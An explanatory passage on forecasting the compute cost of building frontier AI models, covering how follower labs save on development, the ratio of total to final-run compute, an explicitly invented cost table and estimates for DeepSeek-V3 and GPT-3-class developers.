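Groups can copy another lab's advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. Both figures are for training the released models, so the difference in total compute could be larger or smaller.

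A follower saves money in two ways. It can skip experiments whose results it already knows, and its final run may be cheaper because of better chips or methods. For example, Cottier calculated that applying the Chinchilla study's findings would allow a developer to match GPT-3 with about a third of the original training compute. The invented figures below are for four developers who build models of equal ability:

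| Developer | Final run | Development | Total | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pioneer | $10 million | $90 million | $100 million | 10 |
| Experienced follower with the same recipe | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Experienced follower with a better recipe | $3 million | $9 million | $12 million | 4 |
| First-time group with half the utilisation | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million | 5 |

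Suppose the pioneer publishes only the $10 million, and a forecaster multiplies it by 3. The resulting $30 million is 2.5 times what the follower with the better recipe would need and less than a third of what the first-time group would need. The first-time group's K is half the pioneer's, but it spends just as much because its low utilisation makes every run more expensive.

Estimates based on real prices also depend heavily on K, the ratio of total compute to final-run compute. DeepSeek-V3's published cost of $5.6 million implies a total of about $8 million if K is 1.5 and $56 million if K is 10. Both totals assume that a first-time group matches DeepSeek's utilisation and pays $2 per GPU-hour, which it might not manage.

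Skill can also determine whether a group tries at all. About ten organisations had developed models like GPT-3 by August 2022. Cottier reasoned that ten times as many could afford such a model with the cheaper training recipe, which suggested about 100 more developers in the next two years. He then cut the forecast to 20 because so few people had the necessary experience. This fivefold cut was based on intuition, and it was larger than the difference between the highest and lowest K in his three cases.

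The shortage of experience may matter less now. Jaffe and Sherburn found that an AI system could choose experiments more efficiently than human experts on small research tasks, so a first-time group can use AI for some of the judgement it lacks. No published project record yet shows whether this reduces the total compute such a group uses.

A forecaster who knows something about the group doesn't need a fixed K. They can start with the cost of the final run at the group's own prices and likely utilisation, then add the cost of the experiments that the group can't borrow from others and an allowance for failed large runs. This allowance should be bigger for a group with no earlier model to compare against.
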